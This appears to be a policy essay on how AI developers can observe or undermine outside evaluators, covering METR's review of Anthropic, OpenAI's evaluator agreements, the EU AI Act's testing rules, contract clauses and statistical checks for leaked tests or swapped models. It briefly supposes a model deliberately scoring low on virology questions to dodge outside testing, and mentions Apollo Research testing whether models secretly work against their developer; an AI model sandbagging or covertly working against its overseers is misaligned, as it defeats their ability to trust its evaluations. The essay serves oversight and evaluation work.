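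METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

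METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic could have sent METR the private report without embedding an evaluator. The interviews and the internal data are better reasons for embedding one, but using them also lets the company's systems record the most about the evaluator's interests.

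### Veto, redaction and attestation

The table compares the November assessment with METR's misalignment review of 20 October and its four-company pilot in the spring.

| METR's work | What the companies could do | What they removed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Approve or refuse the use of their non-public information | Nothing further that mattered to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
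| Misalignment review, 20 October | Veto the review | Nothing |
| Assessment of AI research, 5 November | Redact any non-public information, though METR could say so | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic probably decided differently in the two cases largely because details of how it speeds up its research would help competitors more than a discussion of misalignment would. The veto matters even though it went unused, because an evaluator may soften a draft to avoid provoking it, and readers would never see the change. An evaluator therefore needs protection from both a veto, which would let the company suppress unfavorable findings, and broad redaction rights, which would let it remove the evidence readers need to check a conclusion.

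OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), evaluators receive access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". If evaluators have to justify each request, they also have to explain part of their plan to OpenAI.

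Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer's intentions. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that the models have not attempted it during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

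On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of that pledge. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule about interviews may cause more trouble, because Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo Research can say so.

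Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a manager switched off a monitor. To publish this, the evaluator has to find independent proof or ask OpenAI to confirm it. By asking, the evaluator would reveal what the engineer had disclosed, and if only three people knew, that would nearly identify the engineer. The evaluator should look for independent proof first and tell employees about this publication rule before interviewing them.

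The AI Evaluator Forum cites posts by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and others, but Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable agreement. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

The letter's signatories want every frontier developer to embed evaluators under at least five conditions. None of these conditions mentions monitoring of the evaluators, though some would limit the effects of such monitoring.

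| Condition | Bearing on surveillance |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest | None directly |
| Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disagree openly | None directly |
| Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings and access, and can reach the board promptly and without filtering | They could disclose any monitoring; the board channel should bypass management |
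| Companies don't retaliate over reasonable methods or unflattering findings | Limits what a company may do with what it learns by watching |
| Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one talks with staff | Candid talks need some privacy, but an employee's access may bring an employee's monitoring |

The last condition could reduce evaluators' privacy. A company could give evaluators the same laptop, accounts and permissions as its senior staff, log every query and still satisfy its wording. The signatories say their list is not comprehensive and cite the AEF-1 standard as an example of more detailed terms. A written limit on who may read records of an evaluator's activity, and for what purpose, would be a useful addition.

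Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture fits poorly with the signatories' first condition, that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. The two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help other companies adopt Claude. Each now expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

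### Who can remove the evaluator

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, too close to the industry, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

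Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. Those terms give Anthropic no veto, which answers part of the criticism, and METR has since published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. But METR still has no right to stay. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer the objection that access can be revoked, but not the one about social ties.

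Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. US bank supervisors work for a public body such as the Federal Reserve. They generally use computers issued by their employer, but they may need to look up the bank's records on its own systems, where the bank can log their searches. A bank can complain about a supervisor but can't dismiss them.

A regulator can dismiss an examiner it has assigned to a company. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra in 2012 after she had spent about seven months examining Goldman Sachs. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

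Nuclear inspectors have stronger rights to use their own equipment, but states can remove them more easily. Under its standard agreement with states, the International Atomic Energy Agency can use its own instruments for measurement and surveillance, and it applies seals that show whether anyone has tampered with a container. But the agency needs a state's approval for each individual inspector, and the state can withdraw that approval later, as Iran did for several experienced inspectors in September 2023. The agency can send others, because the state must still allow inspections.

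METR's team at Anthropic has neither of the inspectors' advantages. It works on Anthropic's equipment, and no published term prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement. An ordinary contract could let an evaluator use its own equipment, but protection against dismissal is harder to get without a law or a regulator.

### Access and evidence

Another criticism is that readers may mistake an evaluator's access for proof. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. For example, METR saw the evidence for its November assessment, but readers of the published version mostly have to rely on METR's judgment.

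Cotra worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but an embedded evaluator often has to decide what would count as evidence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights.

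Some evidence is dangerous or valuable to competitors, so the alternative to a trusted outside reader may be no outside reader. That is a fair reason to embed an evaluator, but not to rely on only one. If METR and another organisation examined the same confidential data separately, the public would learn more from their agreement than from either one's findings alone, even with the data redacted. The AI Evaluator Forum's second condition would help only if the evaluators' subjects overlapped. OpenAI has given each of its four evaluators a different focus, so it will get wider coverage but less of this cross-checking.

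### Keeping notes and suspicions private

An embedded evaluator can't hide everything from the company, but it can keep its own confidential material separate from the company's. Company data would stay on company premises, while the evaluator's notes, drafts and list of suspicions would stay on devices and storage that the evaluator controls. No developer appears to have publicly promised all of this.

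Notes will sometimes contain company secrets too. An evaluator will find it easier to get permission to use its own devices if it can show how it protects those secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. An agreement could let evaluators take ordinary notes out of the building and keep the most sensitive ones on a machine that stays there.

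Searches need a different approach. Suppose the evaluator suspects that someone switched off monitoring for one of the company's 400 internal projects. Searching for that project by name would reveal the suspicion. The evaluator can instead ask on its first day for a year of monitoring settings for all 400, and search them on an offline computer it has brought. The company would see the broad request but not the searches. Its security staff could inspect the computer on arrival and keep it on the premises, while only the evaluator had the password. At the end, both sides could watch someone destroy the disk. This method fails if the company leaves the incriminating records out of the copy, so the evaluator should compare a sample with the live system.

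The evaluator also needs a private room, with no company microphones or cameras, for interviews and internal discussion. It can hide its interest in one witness by asking the same core questions of 15 people, including some who have no connection to what it suspects. The company should tell staff in writing that they may speak freely and that managers may not ask what they said, though an employee may still choose to tell a manager.

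If the evaluator drafts its report in its own storage, the company first sees the text when the evaluator submits it for redaction. The evaluator can then show readers what changed during redaction. When Anthropic planned to revise its February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review, with an appendix on the differences. A similar record for redactions would help readers, as long as it did not reveal the redacted material.

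The evaluator should be able to reach the board without using company email or going through an executive. Before work starts, the evaluator can agree on a named director who is not an employee as its contact, and on a phone number or address outside the company's systems. Monthly calls are safer than calls only when something is wrong, because a sudden request to speak to the board would warn the people under suspicion.

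## Agreements, standards and laws that limit what the developer may see or do

An evaluator working inside a company usually has only the rights in its contract. EU law lets one evaluator, the European Commission, order a developer to stop recording the Commission's tests. Other evaluators depend on a voluntary EU code, on standards that evaluators and researchers have proposed, and on what they can negotiate.

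### The Commission's own tests

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It has been able to enforce this power since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

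The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. To evaluate a model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the access it needs and a deadline for providing it. It can ask for an API, the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, or any access that the developer's employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed. The developer must ensure that the access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation", which seems to rule out a tight rate limit.

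Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require the developer to "disable any logging measures that could track or record the Commission's access". This appears to cover metadata as well as test content, since a log of who connected and when is a record of access. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed this power because a developer that watches the testing could adapt the model's behaviour to it.

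The developer can keep logging unless the Commission tells it to stop, and the order may cover only what is needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reported that the draft would have let the Commission order developers to "disable and remove" logging measures. The final text has only "disable". The Commission may therefore be unable to make a developer erase what it has already recorded, so it should give the order before it sends its first question. It can check compliance by asking for access to the hosting machines, but an inspector could still miss a hidden copy.

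The procedure also gives the developer considerable warning. Article 92 requires the Commission to state the purpose of and reasons for its request. The developer may object to an appointed expert on grounds such as a lack of independence, so it presumably learns the expert's name. It may therefore know who is testing, roughly when, and what they suspect before testing starts.

Test material could also reach the developer's side afterwards. If the Commission proposes a fine, the company receives the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts redacted, and has at least 21 days to respond. Named outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company can normally see the Commission's file without redactions, but they may not show it to the company. The Commission does not have to disclose its internal documents, and in exceptional cases it can withhold others.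 A company accused based on a test needs some way to contest it, and this arrangement at least keeps the questions from the staff who train its models. Before supplying questions to the Commission, an evaluator should ask whether they would count as internal documents.

The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation. Uuk had asked for periods that reflect the model's complexity and risk, with a right to extend them, but the final text lets the Commission set the length in each decision. The Commission could therefore demand several months.

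The first enforcement steps were milder. On 24 August the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such a request does not in itself give the AI Office access to a model.

### The EU Code of Practice

Most outside evaluators do not work for the Commission. For them, the most useful EU text is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance in other ways. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025.

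Negotiators argued over outside testing throughout the drafting of the Code of Practice. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of the riskiest models. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would also have required developers to tell the AI Office whether outside assessments had influenced a release. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) exempted models that "can be deemed sufficiently safe" from outside assessment. The think tank interface, which supported compulsory outside assessment, described it as arguably the most contentious measure and reported growing opposition from industry.

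The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), keeps the duty but allows two exceptions. Under one, a developer can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be one of its own earlier models. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm. The new model must also score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk.

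Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a quick virology benchmark. A new model that scores 59% could qualify for the exception, while one that scores 75% probably could not. But a model that deliberately does badly on virology questions could also score 59%, and the developer might then skip the outside test most likely to expose it. The Code restricts the exception by calling for developers to guard against such deception in their own testing and to leave a safety margin for measurement errors, but whether they can skip outside testing still depends on their own measurements.

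The other exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

#### Storage and analysis of the tests

Appendix 3.5 of the Code forbids developers to store or analyse the prompts and model answers from external pre-release tests without the evaluators' "express permission". A signatory that stores all traffic for 30 days by default, as Anthropic does for its Covered Models, would therefore need the evaluator's permission. It is unclear whether accepting the standard API terms counts as express permission.

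Read strictly, the ban on analysis would also prohibit scanning the prompts with a misuse classifier. After the incidents of 2026, few developers would accept that for a model with reduced safeguards, so an evaluator will often have to permit some analysis. The evaluator can still limit the permission to automatic scanning during the test and refuse storage.

The ban does not mention metadata, so a developer could comply with it and still record that a biosecurity group sent 400 paired requests to two versions of a model.

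Another part of the Code may conflict with limits on what developers can see. It requires them to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. The Code does not exempt outside evaluators' tests, and a developer can't supply samples that it was not allowed to keep. However, the Code lets evaluators report directly to the AI Office on the access and resources they received. An evaluator could propose sending the samples directly too, so that the developer does not see them.

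The ban protects only "independent external" evaluators, meaning those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A firm that depends on one developer's fees might not be covered. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

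#### Time, quota and publication

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, but the Code sets no fixed minimum. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a requirement, but a developer could argue for less in a particular case. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5.

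Evaluators must also receive a computing budget large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. At 20,000 tokens a minute, even four weeks would allow only about 806 million tokens, less than the billion needed for the test in the earlier example.

Once a model is on the market, developers must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, to its chain of thought if there is one, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement also has an exception for similarly safe or safer models. Developers may store and analyse these evaluators' results only to assess and reduce the model's risks, and they may not train on the tests without express permission. Like Anthropic's promise to use stored text only for safety, this limit could still let a developer adjust a filter to the exact questions in a test.

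After a model's release, evaluators also gain protection from "legal or technical retaliation" for testing it or publishing what they find. To qualify, they must meet several conditions, such as not disrupting the service and not using their findings to threaten anyone. The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

Evaluators are not parties to the Code, so they presumably can't sue a developer for breaking it, though they can complain to the AI Office. If their contract with the developer repeated the Code's wording, they could sue the developer for breach of contract.

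### Rules in the United States

The US measures described earlier do less to limit what developers see. The testing framework under the June 2026 executive order is still unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it restricts logging or prevents a developer from changing the model while the government has access.

OpenAI cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for its embedded assessments, but the published limits on what OpenAI may redact come from its agreements with the evaluators. An evaluator working with another developer would therefore have to negotiate its own limits.

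California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. Readers can't learn from this disclosure how long the evaluators had or who read their tests.

### Access levels and the AEF-1 standard

The Code requires "adequate" access but doesn't define the term precisely. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to define it using three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it. They matched the levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

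| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several checkpoints and to a version without safety training; chain of thought; filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's data; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Detailed evaluation methods, settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
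| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal calculations; retraining with the evaluator's own objective | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. They think the Code already requires at least AL1, though they acknowledge that others may read it differently. When they wrote, no outside evaluator appeared to have had AL3's white-box access to a closed model.

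None of the levels requires the developer to stay away from the evaluator's tests. The paper discusses secrecy mainly as protection for the developer, and one safeguard it suggests is an audit trail of which files evaluators opened and what they did. Evaluators at AL3 would probably leave the most revealing trail, because they could inspect the most. An agreement that promises "AL2 access" would therefore settle the depth and length of the testing, but the evaluator would need separate terms on privacy.

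AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, known weaknesses and the developer's own test results. If customers can retrain a model, evaluators should be able to as well.

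Under section 2.2 of AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. These two conditions concern money and control, so an evaluator could satisfy both while the developer logged every question. METR uses the standard's checklist in its reports, including the Frontier Risk Report. A public list of other adopters is hard to find.

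Bak-Coleman argues that the conditions are too weak even on conflicts of interest. The checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credited someone who had recently left OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't disclose this. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about conflicts from the previous 48 months.

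Control by a competitor is another gap. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose that but does not forbid the assessment. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but OpenAI has reason to want to know who owns a company that studies the inside of its models.

The missing question about recent employment would be easy to add. Barring everyone with recent ties to a developer would be harder, because many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. Uuk proposed that the EU accept such people as experts until August 2028 and become stricter once more evaluators are available. Under the final regulation, the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and every expert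 must declare their interests, which the draft had not required. For now, disclosure seems better than a ban, as long as it includes past jobs and pending offers.

### Clauses for an evaluation agreement

An evaluator can base much of its contract on existing rules and company policies. The table lists eight clauses, the closest existing rule or policy for each, and the evidence that could reveal a breach.

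| Clause | Closest existing model | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Only named people may read stored tests | Anthropic admits only approved reviewers to text from its Covered Models; under the Code, storing or analysing pre-release tests needs the evaluator's permission | An unexpected name in the access record; a message or witness showing that others read the text |
| No training on the tests | The Code, for tests after release; OpenAI's and Anthropic's API terms | Test questions in the training data; a higher score on old questions than on fresh ones |
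| Deletion by a fixed date | Anthropic's automatic deletion after 30 days, with exceptions | A copy that turns up later, or that an inspector finds in a backup |
| A record of every access to the logs | Anthropic offers eligible organisations a record of who opened their text | A missing entry for a reading that the evaluator knows took place |
| One fixed model version | The proposal for a minimum testing period, under which developers would file a hash of each checkpoint | A hash that no longer matches |
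| A guaranteed quota | The European Commission can set a minimum throughput for its own tests | The evaluator's record of request times and error messages |
| No suspension without cause | The Code bans technical retaliation after release | Error messages, and a missing or implausible explanation from the developer |
| Prompt notice of a breach | The Code's provisions on outside evaluators include no such duty | Internal messages showing when staff learned of the breach |

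An evaluator can prove a breach of the quota or suspension clause from its own records, but the developer holds the evidence for most of the other clauses. The contract can partly fix this by requiring the developer to send the evaluator each day's access record, with numbered entries so that gaps show. It can also treat a missing record as a breach unless the developer shows otherwise. Developers will probably resist this second term, but they can avoid triggering it by keeping the records they promised.

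The clause on reading should state what the evaluator permits. For example, it could let the developer run automatic misuse checks during the testing window and store only the text they flag. One named reviewer who does not work on the model or its filters could read that text, and the developer would have to delete it within 30 days. The training clause should also forbid staff from writing questions similar to the tests, tuning on the tests or using them to choose a checkpoint. The contract should cover metadata separately by limiting who may see the account's name and pattern of requests.

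A "fixed version" has to include the model's tools and safety measures as well as its weights. Under the Code, versions of a model can differ in their tools or safety measures alone, and a contract should follow that definition. Otherwise the developer could tighten a filter halfway through the test and truthfully report that the model had not changed. If the developer has to fix a bug, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the contract should require it to notify the evaluator and allow enough extra time to repeat the affected runs.

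Developers need an exception to the ban on suspension so they can cut off an account at once in an emergency, such as a stolen key or an agent attacking real systems. The rules could require the developer to explain the suspension in writing within a few hours, restore access when the danger has passed, and extend the testing window by the time lost.

EU data protection law is a useful model for breach notices. A company generally has 72 hours after discovering a leak of personal data to tell the regulator. A secret set of virology questions is not personal data, so the contract itself has to require notice. This requirement should cover accidental access by the developer's own staff as well as theft by outsiders, and the notice should identify the exposed questions so that the evaluator can stop using them.

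The contract should also say what happens after a breach. A court would struggle to put a price on a spoiled test, but the two sides can agree in advance that the developer will pay the cost of replacing it, such as the $60,000 for 200 questions in the earlier example. A large developer could easily afford that, so the evaluator should also keep the right to publish that a breach happened without the developer's approval.

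## Checking afterwards whether the tests leaked or the model was changed

A contract lets an evaluator act on a breach only if the evaluator notices it. The evaluator can run some checks alone, by comparing scores or accounts. Other checks require the developer to supply a proof or open its records.

### Comparing exposed questions with unseen ones

Suppose the biosecurity evaluator has 400 virology questions and splits them at random into two halves before its first test. It sends 200 through the API in March and keeps the other 200 offline. When the developer releases a model trained after March, the evaluator sends it all 400 in shuffled order. The new model answers 70% of the exposed questions and 60% of the unseen ones. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

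√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.047.

The 10-point gap is therefore about 2.1 standard errors. Without a leak, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time. This is enough to justify asking the developer for an explanation but not to make an accusation, because an evaluator who checks ten clean models this way has about a 30% chance of finding at least one such gap.

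The split has to be random because the halves could otherwise differ in difficulty. An evaluator that holds back its hardest questions will see a lower score on the unseen half even if nobody opened the logs. For the same reason, questions withheld because they are dangerous can't serve as the unseen half. In a test for dangerous abilities, the evaluator should also look for a lower score on the seen half, since a developer that misused the logs would want the model to fail those questions.

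Small leaks are much harder to find. To have an 80% chance of noticing a gap between 70% and 65%, while limiting false alarms to 5%, the evaluator needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

questions a side, or about 1,400. At the $300 per question assumed earlier, the two halves would cost about $840,000. With 200 a side, the evaluator would notice the same gap only about one time in five, so finding nothing on a set that small mainly rules out gaps of 13 points or more. An evaluator who retires 200 questions after every round can do better cheaply. It sends the old questions again alongside the next fresh set and pools the results, reaching 1,400 a side after seven comparisons. The pooled figure shows the average leak over seven models and could miss a single bad one.

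Equal scores on the two halves don't clear the developer either. If its staff wrote imitations of the logged questions or tuned the model on the recorded test, scores on both halves may rise. An evaluator who suspects this needs a test of the same skill in a different format, preferably written by someone else.

Scale AI made a comparison of this kind in 2024. GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, had been public since 2021, so it was too late to split it at random. Scale AI instead wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones by human solve rate, number of steps and size of answer. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse on them at almost every model size. The leading models of the time showed little sign of this drop.

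Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of GPT-5.4 Pro on FrontierMath, described earlier, is a newer example. On Tiers 1–3, the model scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but the standard error was about 7.5 points. With only 53 held-back problems, Epoch AI could have reliably detected only a gap of about 21 points or more.

### Planting marked questions

An evaluator can also plant made-up facts in its questions that a model could have learned only there. Suppose 20 of the logged questions each mention a different fictional laboratory product and its storage temperature. The evaluator picked each temperature at random from ten possible values. Later, it asks the new model for each product's storage temperature. A model that never saw the questions would guess about two correctly, and would get seven or more right only about once in 400 attempts.

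If the evaluator gives each developer different temperatures, a correct answer also shows whose copy leaked, but not how it leaked. A contractor may have passed the questions on, or one of the evaluator's own staff may have pasted them into a consumer chat app.

A unique string, such as a long random number, gives stronger evidence because a model has almost no chance of guessing it. But it is also easier to remove. BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, includes one in its files so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. A developer with bad intentions could instead strip random-looking strings from an evaluator's questions and keep the rest.

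Paraphrasing removes most marks. A contractor who rewrites the virology questions will drop a meaningless number and may replace the invented product with a real one. If a stronger model writes the answers, it may correct the false fact. Even when the marks are left intact, models often fail to memorise a detail they saw once in training, so a model's failure to recall them is only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the tests.

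Marks like these can't show that an employee read the logs. To detect that, an evaluator could include a web address that appears nowhere else and watch for visits. Automatic security scanners also open links, so the evaluator would need to ask the developer whether a visit came from a person or a scanner.

### Comparing the evaluator's account with a customer's

The evaluator can check whether the developer changed the model by comparing the answers its own account gets with those an ordinary customer's account gets. The earlier version of this check compared test scores, which used up secret questions. Harmless prompts also work, because different models rarely phrase their answers the same way.

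The evaluator sends the same prompts many times from both accounts. It should choose commonplace prompts, so that the match doesn't link the accounts. It then measures how similar the answers are within each account and between the two. One standard measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are answers from one account, y and y′ are answers from the other, k scores how alike two texts are, and E is the average. If the same model answers both accounts, the result should be close to zero. The evaluator then shuffles the account labels at random a thousand times, recalculating the result each time. If the original result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the evaluator has evidence of a difference.

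Cai, Shi and colleagues tried such tests in 2025 against providers attempting to evade them. They found that methods using only text did not reliably detect subtle changes, such as compressing the model or substituting another one some of the time. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many APIs don't provide them. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites their finding that such tests fail when the provider replaces 20% of the answers or fewer. This is largely because, when only a fifth of the answers come from another model, the discrepancy shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the evaluator needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect it.

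That weakness matters more to customers than to evaluators. A provider can save money on a few requests at a time, but a developer that wants to lower a virology score has to change many of the answers in that test. If it changed only those answers, the evaluator's harmless prompts would go to the normal model and show no difference, so some of the comparison has to use prompts on the sensitive subject.

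*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses partial substitution. It builds a reference fingerprint for each of 16 models from ten families, then estimates which model a reseller is using and for what share of requests. This method suits checks on a reseller, but when the developer itself is the suspect, its own API can't provide a trustworthy reference, so an evaluator has to get one through a customer's account.

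Comparing accounts would miss some changes to a model, such as one that Anthropic disclosed for Claude Fable 5. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the system card published on 9 June 2026 warned that Anthropic would silently degrade the model's performance if a classifier detected someone using it for "frontier LLM development", which the terms of service forbade. An evaluator testing whether Fable 5 could automate AI research might have triggered this from any account, and the results from both accounts would have looked the same. To measure such an effect, an evaluator could give the model the same programming task in two settings, such as training a chatbot and forecasting the weather.

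Fable 5 also passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't easily tell which model they were getting.

### Proofs of which model answered

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights, while statistical tests can suggest that two accounts received different models. On 2 November 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and other institutions released FlashProve, a prototype for producing such proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model.

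The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that weights matching the commitment produce that answer to that question. Anyone with the commitment, question, answer and proof can check this without learning the weights.

FlashProve's developers tried it on Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

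| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model; covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Extra GPU time | About 72 times that of running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

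According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would take about nine seconds. Its 72-fold overhead would be far too high for every customer's request, but could be acceptable for a short evaluation. One GPU would prove 200 virology answers of 1,024 tokens each in about half an hour, and the evaluator would check them in about an hour.

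An evaluator can also ask for proofs of a random sample of the answers. If the developer used another model for 10% of the answers, checking 50 chosen at random would miss it only about 0.5% of the time. The evaluator must choose the sample after it has received all the answers, so that the developer can't use the correct model only for the ones it will have to prove.

These proofs do not hide the query, so an evaluator that uses FlashProve exposes its tests exactly as it would through an ordinary API.

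A proof shows only that the answer came from the committed weights. The developer could still publish one commitment for evaluators and use different weights for customers, so the evaluator has to check that customers' proofs match the same commitment. This check would catch a mismatch like the one with Llama 4, where Meta had one variant ranked and released another. It wouldn't catch a filter outside the model that blocks answers for one account.

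FlashProve isn't ready for closed frontier models. It doesn't prove the calculation that a provider's servers normally perform. *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system, explains that FlashProve replaces the model with a whole-number version built from a compressed release of Maverick's weights. Song objects that the two versions can diverge over long texts, leaving an honest provider unable to prove its own answer. A dishonest provider could blame its failed proofs on the same problem, so an evaluator would have to agree in advance how many failures it will accept. FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't cover hidden instructions or hidden reasoning, which most closed models use.

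The team wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound but does not promise that the running code matches the protocol. A person still has to compare the two. Anthropic describes the work as intermediate progress.

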